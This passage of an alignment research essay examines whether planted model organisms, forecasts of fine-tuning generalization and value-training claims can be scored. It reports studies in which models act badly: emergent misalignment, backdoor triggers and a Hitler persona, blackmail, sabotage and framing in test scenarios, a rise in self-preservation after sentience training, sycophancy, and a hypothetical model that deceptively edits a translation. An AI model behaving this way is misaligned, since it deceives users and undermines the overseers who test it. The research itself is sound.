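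He and colleagues also planted emergent misalignment, which had no single trigger. PEARL cut the rate of misaligned answers from 29.5% to 1.02%, and the rate stayed below 2% even after training on another 18,000 examples of insecure code. After SFT, the same examples raised the rate from 3.83% to 14.82%. PEARL's result is impressive, but its main score comes from the eight standard questions, which Dubiński and colleagues' narrowed models also passed. Repeating the test with the Python instruction would show whether PEARL had done more than narrow the behaviour.

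### Triggers nobody thought of

Researchers can know what a model was trained on without knowing every prompt that will bring out a bad disposition. Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes, such as teaching a class, and found no broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1 on the same data. Its rate of misaligned answers was near zero on plain test questions, but 7.1% when the questions included a note about preparing class materials.

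An instruction can trigger the trained behavior even when it means the opposite of the instruction used in training. In another experiment, the team taught GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Hitler when a question used a distinctive format. To keep the persona from appearing more widely, they added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every training example. This worked in most runs when the test prompt had no such instruction. When the test prompt included it, nearly every model said its name was Hitler. Many also did so when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which a tester might well have chosen as a safe control.

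A planted disposition is also a poor guide to one that developed over the whole of training, because the stage at which a disposition forms can affect how easily it can be removed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes experiments that blocked one pattern in a model's internal activity. Blocking it during fine-tuning on misaligned data prevented the misalignment completely, but blocking it after fine-tuning had made the model misaligned removed only about a third of the misalignment. In an organism whose misalignment came from a single artificial pattern of activity, however, blocking at that late stage eliminated the misalignment from all 2,800 replies. Testing late blocking only on that organism would have led researchers to conclude, wrongly, that it removes misalignment completely.

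Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* suggests working on habits that models already have. Researchers could collect a few examples of a current model's reward hacking, train against them, and measure whether the model also stops cheating in other ways. Or they could try to make a model answer harmful questions it usually refuses, without training it on correct answers. Refusal is a useful stand-in because developers instil it deliberately and thoroughly. These tests lack the clean checkpoint from before planting that a planted testbed provides, but the behaviour they target is more deeply ingrained.

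### How much a pass or a failure counts

As with planted facts, failing to remove a planted disposition is stronger evidence about a method than succeeding. A planted behaviour is usually recent and narrow, so a method that can't remove it is unlikely to remove a disposition that formed over months of training. A successful removal may only mean that the planted behaviour was weak.

The argument holds for some organisms and not for others. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a method is good, meaning that it would work on real dispositions, or poor. With invented pass rates for each kind of method, Bayes' rule gives the following:

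| Organism | Good methods that pass | Poor methods that pass | Chance the method is good after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Stubborn | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |

The argument holds for the fragile organism, where a method's failure to remove the disposition is strong evidence against the method and a success is almost no evidence for it. With the stubborn organism, a success is strong evidence that the method works, while a failure is almost no evidence that it doesn't.

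Planted backdoors vary widely in how hard they are to remove. The Sleeper Agents replicators examined backdoored models that three other groups or researchers had built, and training on ordinary helpful replies removed the backdoor from all of them with little damage. Redwood Research warns that such organisms may be "shallow" in a way that real scheming is not. The small Llama organism, however, kept its backdoor even when the replicators retrained all its weights. A new method's failure on that organism would be weak evidence about whether the method works on a real disposition, which might be easier to remove.

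A failure can also be specific to the planted disposition. ACT and BCT made Africa and Mani's organisms more sycophantic, although earlier researchers had used the same kind of training to reduce sycophancy in ordinary models. Both procedures train the model to copy its own behaviour on the plain prompt. An ordinary model usually answers that prompt honestly, but the organisms had often learned to be sycophantic there too, so the training reinforced the fault. It would be a mistake to reject ACT and BCT for ordinary models because of this failure.

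Researchers can find out how hard a model organism's planted behaviour is to remove by trying crude training first, such as training the model to talk like a pirate. If that removes the behaviour, a more sophisticated method's success on the same organism is almost no evidence that the method is good. A method's failure also tells researchers little if nothing anyone has tried removes the behaviour. The most useful organisms keep the behaviour through crude training but lose it under at least one other method that preserves their general abilities, because only those organisms let researchers tell good methods from poor ones.

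## Can predictions of how training will generalize be scored?

Researchers can score a prediction about a training run by writing it down beforehand and comparing it with measurements taken after the run. This is easier to settle than a claim that training has removed some knowledge or habit from a model, which can fail years later when someone finds a way to bring it out that the researchers missed.

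Researchers missed a chance to collect predictions of emergent misalignment that could be scored. Before the finding was published, a survey asked experts to rate how surprising various results would be, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. These ratings aren't probabilities, so nobody can calculate from them how wrong the experts' expectations were. In 2026, several teams published forecasts precise enough to score.

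### Answers that training produces

In tests of detection and removal, researchers plant the answer, whereas in a test of prediction, the training produces it. The researchers choose the training data but don't need to know its effect in advance. The test is just as good if they train a model to praise bad essays without knowing whether it will also start accepting wrong sums.

Testing forecasts of how training will generalize avoids some of the problems with planting. The outcome includes side effects that nobody designed, although the training data may still be artificial. Harmless training runs also supply the clean cases that AuditBench lacked, so the test can measure false alarms. The main disadvantage is that every new answer requires another training run.

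The forecast can be made after training. In most of these studies, the researchers trained the models first and then hid the results from the forecaster, which works as well as forecasting beforehand if nothing about the results leaks. A leak can be indirect, for example if the researchers adjust a forecasting method after seeing which settings come closest to the right answer.

How much one training run can settle depends on the wording of the forecast. One run can show whether "The rate of accepted wrong sums will rise by 5 to 15 points" is right. "There is a 70% chance that it will rise" is compatible with either outcome, so researchers need many such forecasts to judge the forecaster. "Training on this kind of data never makes a model worse" covers runs that nobody has tried, so a test can refute it but cannot confirm it.

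### AlignmentForecastBench

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest of these tests, with over 5,000 questions. Each question covers one model, one dataset and one kind of failure, such as deception or sycophancy. The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure meaningfully more common.

The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one subtle fault in one field, such as invented statistics in medical answers. Six contain ordinary factual questions and answers. The other 16 come from two real collections of training data, and in most of these 16, faulty examples make up 10%, 25% or 50% of the mix.

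To measure a failure, the team wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer each. Every model answered each question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after. The team said a failure had "emerged" only if the increase in misaligned answers passed two checks.

The first was statistical. The misaligned answer had to become more common across the 200 questions by more than chance would explain, at the usual 5% significance level. But with 200 questions, a rise of half a percentage point can pass, and almost any fine-tuning changes a model slightly. So the average increase also had to exceed a floor:

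$$\tau=\mu+K\sigma.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average change in that failure when the team fine-tuned the same model on the six harmless datasets, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those changes. The team chose $K$ for each model so that harmless training would cross the floor no more than 5% of the time. In an invented example, harmless training raises a model's sycophancy by 0.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If $K$ is 2, the floor is 1 point, and a rise of 0.8 points doesn't count even if it is statistically significant.

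The team fitted its forecasting methods on 12 weaker models and tested them on the five strongest, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. It also held out nine datasets, so every test question involved both a new model and new data. This imitates the position of a developer who has results from older models and wants to predict what will happen to the next one. Of the 426 test cases, 95 (about 22%) emerged.

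### Two scores for a probability

Chen and colleagues report two main scores. The first, AUROC, measures how well a forecaster ranks cases. It is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case that emerged than to a randomly chosen case that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The second, the Brier score, also depends on the probabilities themselves. For $N$ forecasts $p_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it didn't, the score is

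$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. A forecast of 70% adds 0.09 to the sum if the failure emerges and 0.49 if it doesn't.

The team first showed 17 leading language models a sample of the training data and a description of the model, then asked them for forecasts. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, had an AUROC of 0.653, and some did no better than guessing. Models forecasting their own training did worse than chance, at 0.448.

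The team's own "decomposed" forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. The Brier score is hard to judge without a baseline. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, which makes 0.134 look as if it removes nearly half the error. But a forecaster who knows only that about 22% of cases emerge can give that answer every time and score

$$0.22\times(1-0.22)^2+0.78\times(0-0.22)^2\approx 0.172.$$

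The decomposed forecaster removes about 22% of this baseline's error. The rate of emergence is also about 22%, but this is a coincidence. The improvement is modest, and most of the uncertainty about individual cases remains.

A forecaster can do well on one score and badly on the other. Given the same information as the team's own forecaster, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785. But its Brier score was 0.206, worse than predicting 22% for every case. Its ranking would help a developer decide which datasets to check first, but the developer would do better to ignore its probabilities.

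### What the decomposed forecaster knows

The forecaster combines four pieces of information with a simple statistical formula:

- how often this kind of failure emerged in the earlier training runs;
- how strongly the dataset pushes toward this failure, as judged by a language model from another model's report on the data;
- how strongly the dataset pushes toward whichever failure it encourages most;
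- how often the target model already picks the misaligned answers.

The third matters because data that causes one failure usually causes several. The first matters even more. A forecaster given only the past frequency of each failure, and not the dataset, would reach an AUROC of 0.713, higher than any of the 17 language models. Its Brier score would be 0.153, and the full forecaster reduces that error by only about 12%.

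That comparison understates the value of reading the data. Past frequencies are the same for every dataset, so they can't help a developer worried about one kind of failure choose between datasets. Chen and colleagues therefore also calculated AUROC separately within each failure and within each dataset. In these tests they fitted the forecaster on slightly less data, which is why its overall AUROC is 0.797 here.

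| Information used | All cases | Within one kind of failure | Within one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past frequency of the failure | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| Past frequency and the model's starting rate | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| All four | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.841 |

Reading the data helps identify dangerous datasets but adds nothing once the dataset is fixed. The forecaster is also poor at distinguishing between models. Three of its four inputs are the same for every model, and the fourth, the starting rate, has a small effect that may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues call their method "mostly a dataset-level hazard estimator".

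Much of the outcome may depend on what that description leaves out. In the team's breakdown of its training cases, differences between datasets explained 33% of the variation in whether a failure emerged. Up to 40% came from particular models reacting differently to particular datasets, though this figure includes measurement noise.

The 426 cases also come from only 27 pairings of a model with a dataset, so the test is smaller than it looks. Six of the nine held-out datasets are versions of one chat collection, UltraChat, three of them with sycophantic examples mixed in. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with other models and datasets held out, the AUROC was mostly between 0.71 and 0.90. The forecaster clearly beats guessing, but its AUROC on a new kind of dataset could be well above or below 0.8.

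### Forecasting spillover between traits

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tried to predict the size of spillovers as well as whether they happen. They fine-tuned models to show each of 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism and risk-taking, using 50 example replies per trait, and measured how far each of the other 23 traits moved. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its version from before instruction training, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

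Each prediction method's score was the Spearman correlation between two rankings of all the trait pairs, one by predicted spillover and one by measured spillover. The correlation is 1 if the rankings match exactly and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with measured spillover | Requires training a model? |
|---|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 | Yes |
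| Instructing the model to show the trait | 0.58 | No |
| Average effect of fine-tuning this model on other traits | 0.58 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) on the same trait | 0.42 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5's forecast | about 0.35 | No |
| Fine-tuning on examples of nothing in particular | 0.34 | Yes |
| Correlations between traits in humans | 0.32 | No |
| The model's forecast about itself | about 0.24 | No |
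| The reverse spillover (train the second trait, measure the first) | 0.18 | Yes |

The best predictor of what training will do to one model is what it did to other models, though two of the three models here are versions of the same one, which may make them unusually alike. A developer can use this method after running the training on cheaper models. For a developer who hasn't trained anything yet, the best predictor in the table is the system prompt. The developer can instruct the model to be cooperative, measure its other traits, and expect fine-tuning for cooperation to change them in a roughly similar way.

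Predicting the average effect of other training reaches a correlation of 0.58, even though this method ignores which trait the training targets. It works because each model tends to change in the same ways under almost any fine-tuning, which Hunter and colleagues call drift. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, showed less concern for the user, refused fewer harmful requests, and generally moved back toward its state before instruction training. Other methods in the table could therefore also reach a respectable correlation by predicting drift rather than the effects of a particular dataset. Chen and colleagues' floor guards against this by subtracting the usual effect of harmless training.

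Claude Opus 5.5 made its forecasts from the trait definitions and test questions, without seeing any results. It predicted the direction of the change correctly 64% of the time, compared with 60% for the models predicting their own changes. Guessing "up" or "down" at random would be right at most half the time. Claude's forecasts were not clearly better when it was told to reason from a particular theory of how models generalize than when it used its own judgement.

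Some of the errors are bad enough to mislead a developer. Cooperative people tend to be agreeable and caring, so the forecast based on human psychology was that training models to cooperate would strengthen those traits. The training instead weakened both and made the models more punitive and more willing to help with harmful requests. Training models to claim that they are sentient, which also looks harmless, strongly increased their tendency toward self-preservation.

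If spillover worked equally in both directions, researchers could plant a dangerous trait, see which harmless traits rose with it, and learn which harmless training to avoid. The last row of the table shows that this doesn't work for fine-tuning, where the correlation between the two directions is 0.18. It works better for GRPO, where the correlation is 0.56.

Hunter and colleagues calculated these correlations only from runs that strengthened the intended trait. They excluded the runs that failed to, including 10 of the 72 main fine-tuning runs, but a developer forecasting in advance wouldn't know which runs to exclude. They also trained each combination only once, so some of the measured spillover may be random variation that no method could predict.

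### Right direction, wrong size

A ranking doesn't show whether a predicted change is the right size. Doubling every prediction would not change the Spearman correlation. Where the forecasts from human psychology predicted a substantial spillover, the measured spillover was typically about 63% as large as predicted.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, illustrate the difference with a method that predicts actual rates. They studied datasets that give a model an odd preference, such as one for pandas, even though people and language models had screened the examples to remove anything related to it.

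Their method simulates training without changing the model's weights. They run the model on the training examples, record its internal activity at the end of each one, and average the results. Then they ask it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and add a multiple of that average to its activity while it answers. If it names pandas more often, they predict that training on the data would have the same effect. For the panda data and the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model, the prediction took 449 seconds of computing time and the training took 2,519.

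In one test, the method predicted that Qwen2.5-32B would choose pandas 23.2% of the time after training. The trained model chose them 63.4% of the time. The method correctly predicted an increase, but a developer who could tolerate a rate of at most 25% and relied on the prediction would have made the wrong decision.

The team's results for Qwen3-14B show both kinds of error.

| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
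|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicts the direction of change correctly in three cases out of four, which looks promising. But its predicted rates are wrong by an average of 40.5 percentage points, only slightly better than the 46-point error from assuming that the training changes nothing.

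The New York result is probably another case of drift. Training on ordinary data, with no hidden preference, also made the model almost stop naming New York. The method may have correctly detected that the special data favoured the city, but the general effect of fine-tuning was much larger and in the opposite direction.

Multiplying the predictions by a fixed number wouldn't correct them. The method underestimated the rise for Reagan by a factor of seven, but it overestimated the effect of harmless instruction data on how often the model gave unsafe answers. For data with no discussion of safety, it predicted a rise from 40.75% to 52.1%, but the measured rate after training was 44.85%.

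The choice of multiple also weakens these results as forecasts. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values between 0 and 8 and used the best result as their prediction. For the same instruction data, doubling the average activity predicted an unsafe rate of 52.1%, while tripling it predicted 1.1%, because such a large addition makes the model produce nonsense. If researchers choose the multiple after seeing how the trained model behaves, that behavior can influence the forecast.

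### The same training on another checkpoint

A forecast that is correct for one model can be wrong for another, even when both are checkpoints (saved copies) from the same pre-training run. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pre-training of the open model OLMo 3 on the same insecure code. They then measured how much this changed the probability of choosing misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The fine-tuning made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the change switched repeatedly as pre-training progressed.

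Common benchmarks would not have revealed the difference between these checkpoints, because scores on them were stable while results on tests of generalization jumped up and down. In one such test, the answers to the example sums ran 1, 2, 3, and the model had to solve the next sum rather than continue the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pre-training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

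Each checkpoint's behaviour nevertheless hardly changed after one more training step, even with a large step size. So a forecast can be meaningful if it specifies a checkpoint, but one about "OLMo 3" in general may have no single right answer.

This can be consistent with the finding that other models are the best guide to spillover. A correlation of 0.71 leaves plenty of room for individual exceptions, and Hunter and colleagues compared only three models, none of them a checkpoint from partway through pre-training. Finished models also differ from one another. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues found the effect in a range of models, but most strongly in GPT-4o and one Qwen coding model. Evans reported in a later talk that it was even stronger in the newer GPT-4.1.

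Forecasts could improve if they used more information about the model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before any fine-tuning, could predict its detailed alignment scores after fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues similarly used their tests of generalization to pick one checkpoint they expected to generalize well and one they expected to generalize badly. After identical further training, the first scored 53% and the second 21% on resistance to prefilling attacks. This is a small success, based mainly on two checkpoints, but the decomposed forecaster mostly misses such differences between models.

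A forecast should specify everything that could change the answer: the exact checkpoint, the data, the training method and settings, the test, and the size of change that would count. For the flattering model from the beginning, a usable forecast might be: "There is a 70% chance that fine-tuning this checkpoint on these 1,000 essay reviews for three passes will raise its rate of accepting wrong sums, on these 200 questions, by 5 to 15 percentage points more than the same amount of neutral training would." Registering the forecast with a date would prevent anyone from adjusting it later.

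### Outcomes that nobody can check

The results so far come from small training runs. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 examples at a time and Hunter and colleagues used 50. Commercial training uses far more data and several stages, often including reinforcement learning. Results differed between fine-tuning and GRPO in the spillover study, so a forecaster tested on one may not work on the other. These limits are practical, since a laboratory with enough money could test forecasts on larger runs.

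The measurements are a more serious problem, because picking the misaligned answer from a list of four is different from behaving badly in a long conversation. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat before training. Training on the filtered data led to fewer misaligned choices in the multiple-choice test. But in 30-turn conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program, GPT-4.1 had an average concern score of 2.91 out of 10 after training on the filtered data and 2.95 after training on all of it, a difference that could easily be chance. A forecast can therefore predict the test results accurately and still be a poor guide to the behaviour the test is meant to represent. The problem is worse for forecasts about values, because researchers first have to agree on which behaviour would show that a model has a given value.

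A fixed list of failures also leaves out unexpected ones. In 2024, a list of 16 known problems would not have included emergent misalignment. Chen and colleagues suggest withholding some kinds of failure while fitting the forecaster, then checking whether it still flags the datasets that cause them. That would be a fair test of whether it can warn of failures in general, at least those that someone can later measure.

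Other forecasts can't be scored yet because they concern models that are too expensive to train today or that depend on methods not yet invented. Researchers can hold out stronger models as a substitute, but the five that Chen and colleagues held out were weaker than the models making the forecasts. Success on those five doesn't show that the method would work on a model much more capable than any its builders have seen. Researchers can record a forecast now and score it when such a model exists, but a developer may have to decide whether to train the model before then.

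Some situations are too dangerous to ever try. For example, a developer might want to know whether a certain kind of training would make a model sabotage a power grid it controlled. Researchers can put the trained model in charge of a simulated grid and score a forecast of how it behaves there. They still won't know whether it would do the same with a real grid, especially if it can recognise the simulation.

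Acting on forecasts also makes them harder to score. Suppose a developer cancels every training run with a predicted risk above 20%. The runs that go ahead will reveal the dangers the forecaster missed, but nobody will find out which cancelled runs would have been harmless. The developer then can't measure the false alarm rate, and a forecaster that is far too cautious can keep its good reputation indefinitely. To prevent this, the developer could train small, isolated models on a random sample of the flagged datasets, if the laboratory can safely contain the predicted failure.

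## Can a testbed show that a value has been instilled?

A developer who trains a model to be honest is predicting that it will also be honest in conversations the training didn't cover. The training record can't confirm this prediction, because it shows which examples the model trained on, not what the model learned from them.

### Three readings of one claim

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on 5,000 conversations in which an assistant gives honest opinions of users' essays, then claims that the training gave the model the value of honesty. The team might mean only that the model is now honest about those 5,000 essays. It can test this by running the model on them again and counting the honest replies. But this is a weak claim, because a model that had memorised the replies would pass.

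The team might instead mean that the model will be honest in new cases of a stated kind, such as reviews of business plans. The team can score that prediction on plans the model has never seen. If 300 plans drawn at random from a large collection produce no dishonest review, the team can be 95% confident that the model would be dishonest about fewer than roughly 1% of that collection, but the test doesn't show whether the model would be honest when giving medical advice.

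Or the team might mean that the model would be honest wherever honesty matters. Let $H(x)$ mean that the model acts honestly in situation $x$, and let $W$ be the set of all situations in which honesty matters. The claim is then

$$\forall x\in W\;\,H(x),\qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad \neg\exists x\in W\;\,\neg H(x).$$

Written the second way, it is an absence claim, so no number of honest replies can prove it. Weakening "always" to "almost always" doesn't help much, because the team would need a random sample of $W$ to measure a rate, and nobody has a list of every situation in which honesty matters.

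### Good scores near the training data and far from it

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to stop Claude models from misbehaving in invented scenarios that gave the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The model could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average. The team then trained it on different kinds of data.

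| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Unethical option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant acts well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The assistant resisted a similar temptation in every plain demonstration, but training on these demonstrations removed only about a third of the misbehaviour. A team that checked only the trained cases could easily have missed the misbehaviour that remained.

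The advice data and the largest set of similar dilemmas led to about the same low score, but the score means more for the advice data. In the advice conversations, a user has the dilemma and the model only discusses it, while in the test the model has the dilemma and can act on it with tools, so the low score confirms a prediction about a rather different kind of case. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

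A model that scores well on tests close to its training data can still misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from that training, it still misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the broader methods.

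The team also trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution, a written statement of the values the company wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The models gave different answers when the team asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so they seem to have connected the constitution more firmly to a character called Claude than to themselves. The gap between the two answers remained even in Opus 4.5. In a related test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, a condition that few people would have thought to test.

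### What else changes when a model learns one value

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured spillover between values in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, presenting political facts accurately and avoiding unnecessary padding, and trained four open models with 7 to 32 billion weights on one value at a time. They did this once with example replies that followed the value (SFT) and once with pairs of replies in which one followed it more closely (DPO). The main analysis covers the 49 values for which they could find enough pairs.

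The test consisted of 11,188 scenarios in which two of the 66 values called for different actions. A language model rated how well each response fitted a given value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a value's average rating was $a$ before training and $a'$ afterwards, the effect of the training on that value was

$$G=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a.\end{cases}$$

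A rise in the rating from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the gap to 1, so $G$ is 0.25. A fall from 0.6 to 0.45 loses a quarter of the original rating, so $G$ is −0.25.

For the value the team was training, $G$ averaged between 0.26 and 0.42 across the eight combinations of model and method. The training clearly worked, but it closed less than half of the gap. That isn't necessarily a failure, because the competing value in each scenario was also legitimate. A model that always avoided padding might leave a helpline number out of its reply to someone in crisis. A high $G$ shows that a model puts the value first more often, but not that it does so in the right cases.

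Training on one value also changed others. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO, the trained value moved by 0.33 on average and each of the others by 0.18, up or down. In the worst case, training on one value lowered the rating of a different value by 79%. Some of this may be the general drift that almost any fine-tuning causes, but it would affect a developer's model either way.

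Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these side effects before training, on the theory that similar values should rise and fall together. Similarity between the values' written definitions predicted almost nothing, with a correlation of 0.05 between predicted and measured effects. Comparing the model's internal activity as it produced replies for and against each value did much better, at 0.45. Such a method could reach at most about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while one value can affect another more than it is affected in return. So people who write a constitution can't tell from its wording which values will affect one another in training.

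Other models were again a better guide, as Hunter and colleagues found for personality traits. When two models had the same kind of training, their patterns of side effects correlated at 0.87 to 0.94. Between SFT and DPO, the correlation was only 0.58 to 0.69. The two methods also used different examples, so the team can't say whether the method or the examples caused the drop. Either way, the side effects of training on honesty evidently depend on how a developer teaches it, and a result for one dataset may not hold for another.

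The study provides the least evidence about the values for which exceptions would be most dangerous. The team needed replies that violated each value, but models often refused to write them for values such as not posing an existential threat to humanity, so the team filtered such values out.

### Tests of belief and their counterparts for values

Researchers have thought harder about whether a model really believes a planted fact than about whether it holds a value. Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, and compared the results with the model's ordinary knowledge.

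They tested whether the model used the false temperature in indirectly related tasks by asking it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. They challenged the belief by telling the model that it had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, and by having a second model argue against the belief for four turns. They also trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and checked whether the model's internal activity on the planted claim looked like its activity on a true one.

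Facts planted through synthetic documents usually passed all three tests unless they contradicted basic knowledge. Facts supplied in the prompt affected models' reasoning on distantly related questions, but the models abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports the same weakness even in models trained to absorb facts from their prompts. A stricter probe, which searched for any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and truths, distinguished most of the planted facts from true ones. Slocum and colleagues caution that this difference might come from the style of the training documents rather than from disbelief.

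Passing one test did not guarantee passing another. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text.

Slocum and colleagues did not study values, and each of their tests is harder to apply to a value. If a model believes that cakes bake at 450°F, its code for an oven should contain that number. It is much less clear what kindness requires in an unfamiliar situation, so someone has to decide that before grading the model's reply. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained models on 156 moral dilemmas and used a logic program to verify that the model could fulfil either of two duties in each dilemma but not both. This proves that each dilemma forces a choice, but it doesn't determine which choice is right.

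Resistance to challenge has the most developed counterpart. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models to take on 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each character. The models first learned from a larger model playing the character, then from 12,000 texts in which they described themselves or talked to themselves in character.

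To test whether the character persisted under pressure, the team began each conversation with an ordinary reply from the untrained model, followed by "Tell me more". They then used a classifier to identify the character from the trained model's next reply. The classifier's F1 score, an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.79 after the first stage of training to 0.95 after both for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen, and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

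The characters were robust, but the classifier may mainly have recognised their style. In the team's example, several characters respond to a user who wants to buy steroids, and all decline, each in a different style. A classifier can easily recognise sarcasm, but that doesn't show what the model would do in a dilemma.

Maiya and colleagues also conclude that their models learned the spirit of the constitution and not just its letter, because traits opposed to the trained ones became less preferred. But they measured preferences with Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, where one trait can gain only if another loses, so some traits had to fall. The fall of the natural opposites is still informative, but a model could show the same pattern just from having learned which words are opposites.

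Liu and colleagues adapted the pressure test to choices. They trained 64 versions of a model on six values each, began each conversation with a reply that violated one of those values, and measured how often the model returned to the value. Versions whose six values had similar internal representations returned more often (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' written definitions made no clear difference.

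Pressure tests are usually harder to interpret for values than for facts, because a good argument should sometimes change how a model acts on a value. Slocum and colleagues count it as depth when a model keeps a planted belief against every argument, but the same firmness about honesty would be a flaw if it led a model to give a suicidal user a harsh review. Graders can also mistake confusion for a change of values. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) put models under pressure by giving them personas, and one group's moral accuracy seemed to drop sharply, but most of the drop came from answers that the grading program could not read.

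The internal test is the hardest to carry over. Researchers can train a truth probe on thousands of uncontroversial facts, but they have no comparable set of values that a model is known to hold. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) describes a more limited test that uses internal activity to predict which of two conflicting values a model will favor. On pairs of values that weren't used to fit the predictor, it worked better for conflicts with helpfulness or autonomy than for conflicts between two protective values. Such predictions are useful, but a model's activity could predict its choices equally well whatever its reasons for them.

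### Two values that pass the same tests

Some researchers think that good behaviour in enough varied, unfamiliar cases makes it reasonable to claim that a value has been instilled. A model that had learned only a few separate habits would probably fail some of those cases. Kutasov and colleagues tend towards this view. Their models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less, and the team concludes that the models had "somewhat" internalised the content. People judge one another in much the same way, as when an employer trusts someone who has been honest in many different situations without testing them in every other one.

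The opposing view is that different values can produce the same good results. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that training on a constitution teaches a model which replies count as compliant, not what the principles mean. A model could then do well on every test while following a rule that nobody intended.

Two hypothetical models behave identically in a thousand varied tests, but one values giving users accurate information and the other values never saying anything that someone could show to be false. Both give honest reviews, admit when they are unsure, refuse to invent citations and stick to correct answers under pressure.

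Then a woman asks each model to translate a letter from her late father, which contains a cruel remark about her. Nobody else she knows reads the language, and she says she will burn the original. The first model translates the remark, while the second leaves it out because the omission will please her and nobody will ever discover it.

Suppose a researcher initially thinks the first value twice as likely as the second. Both values predict a pass on all thousand tests, so after a thousand passes the odds are still 2 to 1. Now suppose the researcher tests the letter, and expects a faithful translation 95% of the time from the first model and 10% of the time from the second. A faithful translation raises the odds to

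$$\frac{2}{1}\times\frac{0.95}{0.10}=\frac{19}{1}.$$

To tell two values apart, a researcher needs a test case where they would lead to different behavior, and only someone who has thought of the second value would know to choose that case. Even then, other values would still fit the results, such as being accurate about everything except the company that built the model. More than one value will fit any finite list of tests.

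Varied tests eliminate many simpler alternatives, and their defenders can argue that most of the remaining ones are contrived and unlikely to result from training. But models do learn narrower rules than their developers intended when the data allow it. With Dubiński and colleagues' recipe data, misalignment appeared only in conversations about fish, and Sonnet 4.5's results are what one would expect if it had partly learned to behave well in scenes that resembled its training.

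Reading transcripts can't establish that a value has been instilled either. Anthropic notes in a post on its audits that when a model goes along with a harmful request, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it and proceeded anyway. Likewise, a model may refuse because it cares about the harm or because it recognises the test.

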